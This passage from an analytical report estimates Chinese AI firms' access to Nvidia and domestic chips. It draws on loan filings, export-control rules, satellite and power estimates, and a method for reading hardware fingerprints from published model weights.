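6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴,

about three times as many as for V3. But the chapters on infrastructure and pre-training, which describe the software and training settings in great detail, give neither the number of chips nor the chip-hours. They mention that DeepSeek tested one of its methods for speeding up the model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which doesn't establish which chips trained it. V4's published weights offer some evidence on that question, including signs of Blackwell chips, but none on how many DeepSeek had.

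If V4-Pro's chips had worked at the same speed as V3's, the run would have taken about 7.9 million chip-hours. V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have needed 160 days, and 10,000 such chips would have needed 33. What DeepSeek has published is consistent with either cluster, so outsiders know less about the machines used for V4 than for V3, though they can estimate the size of the run about as well.

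## Rented, overseas, smuggled and Chinese-made chips

A Chinese AI company can own chips, rent them in China, connect remotely to chips in another country, or use machines smuggled into China. The number of chips it "has" depends on which of these an observer counts. Each route also leaves different records, which are available to different people.

| How the company gets its chips | Records | Who can read them |
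|---|---|---|
| Buys them under a US licence | Licence application, customs declarations, Beijing's permit | US and Chinese officials; the public only through leaks or Congress |
| Rents them in China | Rental contract; an entry in the loan register if the owner borrowed against the machines | The two companies; anyone who searches the register |
| Reaches them abroad | Contract with a foreign data centre, local import records, sometimes a US licence | The data centre, its host government, US officials |
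| Uses smuggled chips | False export papers, serial numbers, sometimes a loan entry | Nvidia and investigators, once they look; anyone who searches the register |
| Buys Chinese-made chips | The maker's sales records | The maker and Chinese officials; investors, if the maker is listed |

Adding companies' chip totals together can count the same chips twice. Moonshot reportedly uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, and both companies could fairly include them. A chip count is also a poor measure of computing power unless the type of chip is known. By peak 16-bit speed, 20,000 H20s are equivalent to about 3,000 H100s, while 20,000 B200s are equivalent to about 45,000.

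### Moonshot's chips

In July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of using banned chips. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. He published no evidence, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

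The law treated the two parts of the accusation differently. Nobody could sell GB300 servers to a Chinese company without a US licence. Remotely using someone else's chips in Thailand was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken the export rules, but did not distinguish between the two parts.

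The US government may have had good evidence from intelligence or from the Thai data centre, but outsiders haven't seen it and can't judge it. They can look for traces of the chips in K3's published weights without relying on anyone's word.

#### The servers in Qingyang

Loan filings that came to light in November describe a different set of machines, 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang, which China has made a national hub for computing. Bloomberg found the filings, and Stan (2026) summarised them in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*.

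The filings show two previous links in the servers' supply chain. A company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, including the spirit Maotai, had recently moved into AI. It sold the servers to Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that distributes DJI drones, according to its website. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan (US$30 million) from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to pay for them. In August it signed a contract to rent them to Moonshot for 432 million yuan, and it pledged both the servers and the contract to the bank. The filings don't show where the drinks company got the servers. Nvidia and Super Micro said they did no business with the companies involved.

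Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in nor approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records.

The entry may have disappeared because the lender corrected a false record, or because someone removed a true one that had become embarrassing. Lingmeixin had a motive to invent a famous tenant, because a contract worth more than twice the loan makes good collateral. But a bank lending 200 million yuan would normally check that the tenant existed and had agreed to pay. The filings are fairly good evidence that the servers exist, since the bank accepted them as security, and weaker evidence that Moonshot uses them. Because register entries can disappear, researchers need to save a copy before they ask anyone about one.

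The prices suggest a black market. The loan alone comes to about US$940,000 per server. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates worldwide chip sales, puts the price of a GB300 at between US$38,000 and US$49,000, so eight of them should cost at most US$392,000. Bloomberg estimated that the rent was about 350 per cent above the American rate. It could not establish whether anyone had a US licence for the servers, but one is unlikely because officials refuse licences for Blackwell chips by default.

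Even if Moonshot did rent these servers, they do not confirm what Kratsios said about K3. Moonshot released K3 in July and the contract dates from August. The deal is also small. At eight chips per server, the usual number, Moonshot would have 256 B300s. If each sustained about 790 trillion useful operations a second (35 per cent of its 16-bit peak, the rate DeepSeek's chips achieved for V3), a run the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take

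9.7 × 10²⁴ / (256 × 7.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.8 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about a year and a half. The servers would be more useful for experiments or for answering customers' questions.

#### Looking abroad

Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported on 6 November that Moonshot also wanted remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe, a kind of access that US law did not then restrict. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says the company mainly wanted capacity for running its models but also asked about training clusters.

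Moonshot had gone further in Indonesia, where it had a US$150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in a data centre. Two people told The Information that the company dropped the deal the week Washington announced its rule on remote access (*China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

The deal's price gives a rough idea of its size. At an assumed US$3 per chip-hour over three years, US$150 million would rent

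150,000,000 / (3 × 8,760 × 3) ≈ 1,900 chips.

That is about seven times as many as in Qingyang, though a shorter contract would mean more chips and a higher price fewer.

Moonshot's dependence on foreign data centres is easier to judge from its plans. The Business Times reported in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. About half of its computing would be abroad if the pace of releases were proportional to computing, but the relationship is looser than that, because a company short of chips can cut back its experiments or customer service before it delays a model.

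### The rule on remote access

American export controls used to depend on where the physical chip went. A Chinese company could not buy a Blackwell server and ship it home, but it could rent one in Jakarta. Since 19 November 2026 the controls have also depended on who uses the chip.

Sellers now need a licence to supply data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H200s or 333 B200s provide. The Indonesian deal would probably have been several times over that limit. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban renting to Chinese customers outright.

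The rule also covers chips already sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose starts serving Chinese companies on this scale. Data centres already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, several of the rule's assertions about whether such arrangements were legal before it took effect are contestable, so the legality of older deals like the alleged one in Thailand is still open to argument.

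A company could try to stay under the limit by spreading its rentals across many data centres. The rule adds data centres together if they are networked to share work and copy data as a single system, but it would not add together ten unconnected data centres with 300 B200s each. Chips in unconnected data centres can answer customers' questions well enough, but they are badly suited to training one large model, because they must constantly exchange results during training. The rule will therefore probably limit training more than it limits answering customers' questions.

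Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. The same chips can train a language model, and a data centre operator may have trouble checking what a customer says it is using them for.

The rule requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments. Nvidia seems to have gone further than the rule required. It told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026).

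US officials will learn from licence applications which Chinese companies use which foreign data centres, information nobody had collected before. But a company that gives up a deal, as Moonshot did, never appears in an application. If it turns to smuggled or Chinese-made chips at home, foreigners will know less about its computing than when it rented abroad. They will also lose leverage, because Indonesia's government can switch off a data centre there, but no foreign government can switch off one in Qingyang.

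### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least US$4.6 billion, or about US$34,000 each. Grunewald's account draws on investigations by several newspapers.

Megaspeed officially owned the chips, but Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Alibaba could therefore use some of the chips and might have been able to seize them if Megaspeed failed to repay. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, who said most of the directors were based in China.

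The estimate of Alibaba's purchases based on its capital spending would also leave out such chips. A company records rent as an operating cost and a loan it makes as a financial asset, and neither counts as buying equipment.

#### The missing 50,000

US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. At their request, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000, or 37 per cent of the total. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

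Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further, saying Nvidia had "counted every one". Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling, but the US Commerce Department added the company to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers to Alice Huang-Connected* (2026).

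The later statement weakens the case for smuggling but leaves questions unanswered. If "substantially all" means 99 per cent, about 1,400 chips are still missing. If it means 95 per cent, 6,800 are, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. If most of the 50,000 were in warehouses, a rental company had left about US$1.7 billion of equipment idle. It may have been waiting for scarce data-centre space, but the idle equipment still needs explaining. A count also covers only the day of the visit, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move machines in time.

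Nvidia had a stake in what its audit found. Megaspeed was one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia, and evidence of smuggling would have helped politicians who wanted tighter controls.

An inspector checking a slowdown agreement would want an independent count, with serial numbers picked at random. If a fraction *m* of the chips is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is

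1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If 37 per cent of the chips were missing, checking ten serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip 99 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Those checks would take little work, but the inspector would need a complete list of what the owner bought and access to every building.

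### The Shanghai project

Some of the best physical evidence comes from the Yangtze River Delta project, a large data-centre complex in Shanghai where companies connected with Alice Huang's family and business associates kept equipment. Reuters searched China's loan register and found up to 764 servers and computing modules there and elsewhere, worth US$270 million (*Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China*, The Korea Times, 2026). The records do not show whether any of the chips were barred from China or how they got there.

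One entry gives enough detail to narrow down the type of chip. It lists 128 servers with eight processors each, or 1,024 in total, and gives their computing power as "989 PFLOPs", or 989,000 trillion operations a second. An H100, H800 or H200 can do 989 trillion, so about a thousand of them would match that figure. The same number of H20s would reach only about 150 PFLOPs. The processors were therefore probably H100s, H800s or H200s. They may have been sold legally, because Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023.

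The inventory of networking equipment suggests a larger cluster. It lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards, which link servers together. Clusters commonly use one card per AI chip, so the site may have had enough cards for about 10,000 chips. This is a loose inference, because operators also put these cards in storage machines and keep spares.

The register shows who financed the servers, but not who used them. An arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence group, leased one batch to Century Litong, a server rental company. Tencent, which owns about 10 per cent of the complex's developer, said it had never owned or operated the site and had no dealings with Megaspeed. The records do not show that Tencent used these servers.

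Later filings are harder to explain innocently. In November 2026, a company called Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan (US$14 million) against equipment at the same project. The Business Times reported that a serial number in the filing identified a GB300 NVL72 rack. The rack is about two metres tall, holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Jensen Huang had once claimed that such machines were too big to smuggle.

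Shipping these chips to China has always required a US licence. A serial number is much better evidence than a vague description, because Nvidia could in principle use it to look up the original buyer. The rack probably wasn't the only collateral, since Epoch AI lists the price of one as US$3 million to US$4 million, far less than the loan.

A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. The lender, which belonged to a Shanghai government agency, had a document describing restricted American chips almost a year before the press found it. Chinese officials could therefore learn about hidden chips from ordinary loan paperwork, though lending against the chips doesn't mean that the state arranged to import them.

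### Chinese-made chips

Chinese developers can avoid American paperwork altogether by buying from Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic makers. ChinaTechNews reports that Zhipu already has a data centre running only on Chinese chips. Foreigners trying to count chips have the least documentation for these.

Huawei has no listed shares and doesn't publish its AI chip sales, whereas Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter and comments on which products sold well. Foreign analysts have to estimate Huawei's numbers from supplies, such as imported processor parts and memory, and their estimates differ widely. Epoch AI collected these estimates for Huawei's two main Ascend chips in 2025, the 910B and the more powerful 910C. The last column below converts them to H100 equivalents using the ratios implied by Epoch AI's own totals, about 0.35 of an H100 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

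| Source | 910B | 910C | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 556,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 392,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both types together | | at most 154,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100 equivalents for 2025. That looks too narrow, because both the Bernstein and the Commerce Department figures fall outside it. Epoch AI relied mainly on SemiAnalysis, whose estimate is the most detailed, and suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China. That may be right, but the range still reflects the uncertainty within SemiAnalysis's account more than the uncertainty about Huawei. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated 180,000, with a range of 130,000 to 240,000.

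Foreign suppliers' sales records used to provide some of the evidence. Huawei imported processor parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from abroad until the United States tightened its controls. As Huawei replaces these parts with Chinese ones, outsiders will lose this source of evidence.

Cambricon is listed in Shanghai, and its accounts show how much a stock-market listing helps. It reported making 127,673 chips in 2025, an increase of 409.84 per cent, so its 2024 output must have been

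127,673 / 5.0984 ≈ 25,042.

Cambricon also reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025, up 201.57 per cent, which implies 38,942 in 2024. That is about 13,900 more than it made that year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to other product lines, so even with exact totals, the number of AI chips is somewhat uncertain. The totals also don't show which developers bought the chips.

### How much computing power China has

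National chip totals matter because any hidden project must draw its chips from them. They are also easier to estimate than one company's holdings, because the estimate doesn't depend on knowing who rents chips from whom.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from its revenue. If *R* is revenue from AI hardware, *s* the share from one type of chip and *p* its average price, the number sold is

*N* = *sR*/*p*.

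Nvidia sold US$4.6 billion worth of H20s in spring 2025. At US$10,000 to US$13,000 each, that is between 354,000 and 460,000 chips. Analysts estimate that it sold about a million H20s in 2024.

The method's estimates are reasonably close to the totals Nvidia has published. Epoch AI's model estimated that 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwells were sold outside China through October 2025. Nvidia's figures were 4 million and 3 million. But revenue shows what Nvidia sold, not where the chips are now. A smuggled chip is already counted in the worldwide total as a sale to a customer in another country.

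The evidence on smuggling and remote access is thinner. Stan reports that SemiAnalysis estimates hundreds of thousands of banned chips have reached China, which could mean 200,000 or 900,000. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A rough count of the rest of that computing power provides a check on this estimate.

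| Source of computing power, to the end of 2025 | Equivalent in H100s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips made in 2024 and 2025 | 710,000 | Epoch AI's central estimates |
| H20s | 210,000 | 1.4 million chips, each 15 per cent of an H100 |
| H800s and the older A800s | 240,000 to 300,000 | Sales of US$9 billion, at US$12,000 per A800 or US$30,000 per H800 |
| Total | about 1.2 million | |

If smuggled and rented chips made up 45 per cent of the whole, they would have to equal

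1.2 million × 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 980,000 H100s.

The cases that have become public don't add up to that many. Two people who know Alice Huang said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Adding all 136,000 of Megaspeed's chips gives 376,000, and the two groups may overlap. Blackwells would close some of the gap, because each is worth more than two H100s. Grunewald's estimate is plausible, but it requires many chips that nobody has publicly identified. The table also leaves out Cambricon and everything made in 2026, and including them would raise the number needed.

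Licensed sales in 2026, the best-documented route, hardly affect the total. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences, which fits reports that several internet companies received about 10,000 each. By that estimate, licensed sales have supplied computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the 1.2 million in the table.

The share also depends on what counts as China's. Chips that Alibaba rents in Malaysia are part of Chinese companies' computing power, but an inspector who visited every data centre in China would not see them.

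### Satellites and electricity

Analysts can use satellite images to estimate how many chips a data centre has, without relying on paperwork. They estimate how much power the site can use from its cooling equipment and electrical substation, then divide by the power each chip needs. This counts chips whether or not their owner bought them legally.

Suppose a site can draw 100 megawatts, and cooling and other overhead use 23 of them. The remaining 77 megawatts could run any of the following.

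| Type of chip | Power per chip, with its share of the server | Number of chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kilowatts | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| GB300 | 1.9 kilowatts | 40,000 | 92,000 |
| Huawei 910C | 1.5 kilowatts | 51,000 | 40,000 |

The power figures are approximate, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values. The same building could hold more than twice as much computing power with one type of chip as with another, and satellite images can't show which type it has.

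Analysts have made sizeable errors even about American sites, where much more information is public. Epoch AI used satellite images of two large Amazon data centres, Amazon's statements and analysts' reports to estimate that the company had about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. Amazon then announced a figure of 1.4 million. For a typical site, Epoch AI's 80 per cent range extends by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. At a Chinese site, analysts would probably also have to guess the type of chip.

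Satellite images wouldn't reveal small hidden clusters. The 32 servers in Qingyang, for example, need about half a megawatt, too little to stand out in a computing hub. A large training cluster would be much harder to hide, but the images wouldn't show whether DeepSeek, a bank or a ministry was using it.

Electricity is better at exposing a false story about where chips went. OBON, a company in Bangkok, reportedly received at least US$2.5 billion worth of servers in a case that led to smuggling charges against a co-founder of Super Micro. At US$45,000 per chip, that would be about 56,000 chips, which would need

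56,000 × 1.9 kilowatts ≈ 106 megawatts.

Grunewald also puts the requirement at more than 100 megawatts and notes that all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. One little-known company would have needed a large part of the country's capacity, so many of the servers were probably somewhere else. Electricity data can't show where they went. The data also wouldn't reveal much about a data centre that switched from training new models to serving customers, since it could keep drawing almost as much power.

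## Identifying chips from published model weights

A model's published weights may carry a trace of the chips used to train it, which a satellite image of the data centre can't show. Developers often don't disclose which chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public indication of the training chips for more than 40 per cent of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site.

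On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, published a method for identifying chips from a model's weights alone. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* links six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group to Blackwell chips. The evidence is a hardware fingerprint, a pattern in a model's weights that shows what kind of chip created their starting values. American officials and journalists had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwells, but none had published technical evidence.

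### How a chip leaves a fingerprint

Every weight in a model needs a starting value before training begins. Developers use random-looking numbers, which a program calculates from a single number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A large model has billions of weights, so the chip splits the job among many parallel threads. In PyTorch, the software that most developers use, the seed gives each thread its own list of numbers. The first thread fills the first position, the second thread fills the second, and so on. Once every thread has placed one number, the first thread starts another round. The number of threads therefore determines where each number goes.

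Here is a tiny example, in which B2 means the second number on thread B's list.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

The two rows agree in the first three positions and nowhere else, although they use the same seed and the same lists.

On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each core runs 2,048 threads if there are enough weights to keep them all busy. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) lists the totals.

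| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (the SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

With the same seed, an H800 and a B200 would generate the same numbers for the first 270,336 positions in a block of weights and different numbers after that. In a block of 100 million weights, only about 0.27 per cent would match, so someone who has the right seed but assumes the wrong chip would reproduce almost none of them.

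### Finding the pattern after training

Training overwrites most of a model's starting weights but leaves some almost unchanged. The model's vocabulary usually contains spare entries for symbols that never appear in the training text, so training barely changes their weights. Other weights change a lot but keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values.

DePue tried different pairs of seed and thread count, generating the starting values each pair would have produced and comparing them with the published weights. DePue then tested the best pair on weights held out of the search. Trying enough pairs will turn up one that fits by luck, but a lucky fit should fail on the held-out weights.

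DePue measured how good each match was in sigma, the typical size of random variation. Chance alone produces a result at least 2 sigma above average about once in 44 tries, and one at least 5 sigma above about once in 3.5 million. If *r* is the correlation between the published weights and the candidate starting values, and *n* is the number of weights compared, the match is roughly

*r*√*n* sigma.

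A trace too faint to see in any single weight can be unmistakable across a whole model. A correlation of 0.02, for example, would be invisible on a graph, but over 10 million weights it would be 63 standard deviations from zero.

The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, so some strong matches would turn up by chance. The best of *M* random results should reach about √(2 ln *M*) sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion. Unemployment Labs puts it at about 8. The best match for each of the six models reached at least 49 sigma, and the highest reached 1,385. Every individual test that the study reports reached at least 20 sigma.

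These figures rule out chance, but not a mistake in the method. If some other kind of hardware arranged the numbers in the same way, even a 1,000-sigma match could identify the wrong chip.

### Which models match which chips

All four companies seem to have switched from Hopper to Blackwell, at different times.

| Company | Earlier model that matches Hopper | Newer models that match Blackwell | Type of Blackwell |
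|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| | | V4-Pro, April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026, and K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

The six Blackwell models may come from only five separate training runs. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, so it could be K3 with further training. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, came out six weeks before K3. Most of it comes from the older Hopper weights, but a small part matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot was probably using some Blackwells for smaller jobs before it released K3.

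The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Those companies could still have Blackwells. A fingerprint dates from when a model was first set up, so an old model that a company keeps improving will keep its old fingerprint. A company might also use its Blackwells only to answer customers' questions.

A Hopper match also does not show that a company obtained its chips legally. The H800, H100 and H200 have the same number of cores and leave the same pattern, but the United States never allowed Nvidia to sell the H100 to China.

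Meituan, a delivery company that also builds models, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI processors. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model, which is consistent with that claim but doesn't show which chips Meituan used.

### Testing the method

DePue checked the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia says it used GB200s for one phase of that model's training, and the fingerprint shows 152 cores, the expected number. The result is encouraging, but a method that was wrong 12 per cent of the time would still get all 24 right about once in 20 attempts.

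Reproducing the starting values on real chips is a more direct test. SecurityLab's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026) reports that DePue used ordinary PyTorch on a B300 to try to recreate 469 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights. The chip produced 461 of them with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 were identical bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived training well enough to test, and a GB200 reproduced all 13.

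#### The AMD alternative

DePue found one other way to produce the Blackwell patterns. AMD's MI300X normally has more processing units than any of these Nvidia chips, but its owner can configure it to use only 148 or 152. It then puts the numbers where a Blackwell would.

AMD and Nvidia chips differ slightly in how they carry out one of the calculations, and DePue used this difference to tell them apart. The two makers' chips disagree on 377 values in V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's version in 363 cases, AMD's in none, and neither in 14. That excludes AMD for V4-Flash, but the same test was inconclusive for the other five models, including K3. The successful run on a GB200 is also inconclusive for K3, because a reconfigured AMD chip could have produced the same arrangement.

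Unemployment Labs considers AMD chips very unlikely for those five, since a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious benefit. Using AMD chips would also make little difference to the argument over export controls, because the United States restricts sales of the MI300X to China too.

### From starting values to a training run

One chip is enough to create a model's starting values, so a company could in principle generate them on a borrowed Blackwell and then train the model on thousands of Hoppers or Huawei chips. The fingerprint alone shows only that someone working on the model had access to at least one Blackwell when the work began.

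It is still likely that Blackwells did most of the training. A training program normally creates the starting values itself, on the chips it is about to use, and moving the model elsewhere afterwards would take extra work. There is also some evidence against a switch to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), is that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of large ones. One exception is GLM-Image, an image generator that Zhipu says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. A developer could also have used different types of chip for different phases, as Nvidia may have done with Nemotron-3 Ultra.

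In a post on X, reproduced in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), DePue announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwells. The study says more cautiously that the fingerprint supports this inference but doesn't prove it. PC Format called the evidence circumstantial. The study's wording fits the evidence better than the post's, but "circumstantial" understates the strength of a pattern that a real B300 can reproduce bit for bit.

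The weights don't reveal where the chips were or who owned them. DeepSeek could have trained V4 on smuggled chips in China or on rented ones in Malaysia, and the fingerprint would be the same. Smuggling would have broken American law, but renting Blackwells abroad was generally lawful when DePue published the study, so a Blackwell match doesn't show that anybody broke the law.

### How many chips each run needed

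DePue also estimated how many Blackwells each model would have needed if they did all of the main training. The estimate divides the size of the run by the work that one chip can do in the time available:

*G* = 6*ND* / (*uPt*),

where *G* is the number of chips, *P* the peak speed of each chip, *u* the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice and *t* the length of the run in seconds. As before, *N* is the number of parameters in use at a time and *D* the number of tokens. DePue assumed that *u* was 35 per cent and that most runs took two to three months.

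DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best model to try this on, because DeepSeek has published both *N* and *D*. Its run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A GB200's chips can each do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 60 days is about 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so

*G* ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ / (0.35 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2,400.

If the run took 90 days, the figure falls to about 1,600. The study's best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500, with a range of 750 to 6,000.

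Plausible assumptions can produce either end of that range. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which Blackwells can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If it did the same for V4-Pro over 90 days, about 800 chips would have been enough. If the run took only 45 days and the chips ran at 20 per cent of their 16-bit peak, DeepSeek would have needed about 5,500.

| Blackwells used to train | Lowest | Best estimate | Highest |
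|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

For the non-DeepSeek models, DePue also had to estimate the number of tokens, according to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*.

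As a check, DePue applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, compared with the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. This was an easy test, because V3's chips happened to run at about 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the rate DePue assumes for every model.

DePue has little confidence in these estimates, and the published figures vary. Four days after the study appeared, SecurityLab reported about 4,500 chips for K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro, presumably from a different version. The cost estimates are even rougher. DePue assumed US$70,000 per chip, based on a report about a data centre in Malaysia for ByteDance, and estimated that the five clusters together would cost more than half a billion dollars to buy. A company that rented the equipment for three months would have paid far less.

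#### Comparing the estimates with other evidence

The estimate for K3 is 8 to 12 times the 256 chips in the disputed Qingyang record, and even the bottom of its range is about four times as many. The chip type doesn't match either, because the Qingyang servers contain B300s, which have 148 cores, and K3's fingerprint shows 152. If Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwells, most of them were somewhere else, and nobody has published a record of where.

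K3's fingerprint fits Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had used GB300s, though it can't distinguish them from GB200s. It also can't show whether Moonshot acquired the servers or used them in Thailand, so it supports his claim about the chips but not his claim that Moonshot broke the export rules.

The evidence on DeepSeek is more consistent. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was developing its next major model with several thousand Blackwell chips. Four months later, DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro. DePue's best estimates for the two models total between 3,000 and 4,000 chips. The models also match different types of Blackwell, so DeepSeek seems to have had access to at least two kinds of system.

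The Information also reported that smugglers had dismantled the chips' servers overseas and brought them into China. DePue's study is not evidence for or against this claim.

### Replies and independent checks

Neither the four companies nor Nvidia appears to have responded publicly to the study. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), DeepSeek did not respond when The Information published its earlier smuggling story, and Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it. Nvidia could say the same about DePue's study without contradicting it, because the chips might have been abroad.

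On 30 November, Nvidia announced a national security team to assess the risks of its products and customers, and said it was hiring a chief compliance officer. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*, links these changes to a Chinese espionage scandal and the congressional hearings that followed, rather than to the fingerprints.

DePue published the code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the tests. SecurityLab noted that by 16 November nobody had independently confirmed all of the conclusions. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models...* (2026) called the evidence strong, but its reporter did not repeat the study.

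The test on V4-Flash should be easy to repeat, since anyone can download the model and rent a B300. If DePue had invented the result, another researcher could expose it in an afternoon. A sceptic wouldn't need to redo the full search through trillions of combinations, because checking a seed is much easier than finding one. This is a big advantage over Kratsios's accusation, which outsiders cannot test, and over the Qingyang filing, which has since changed.

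### What happens if firms stop publishing weights

DePue could examine these models only because their developers had posted the weights. Outsiders cannot run the same test on a model that a company keeps on its own servers, including any it builds only for its own research.

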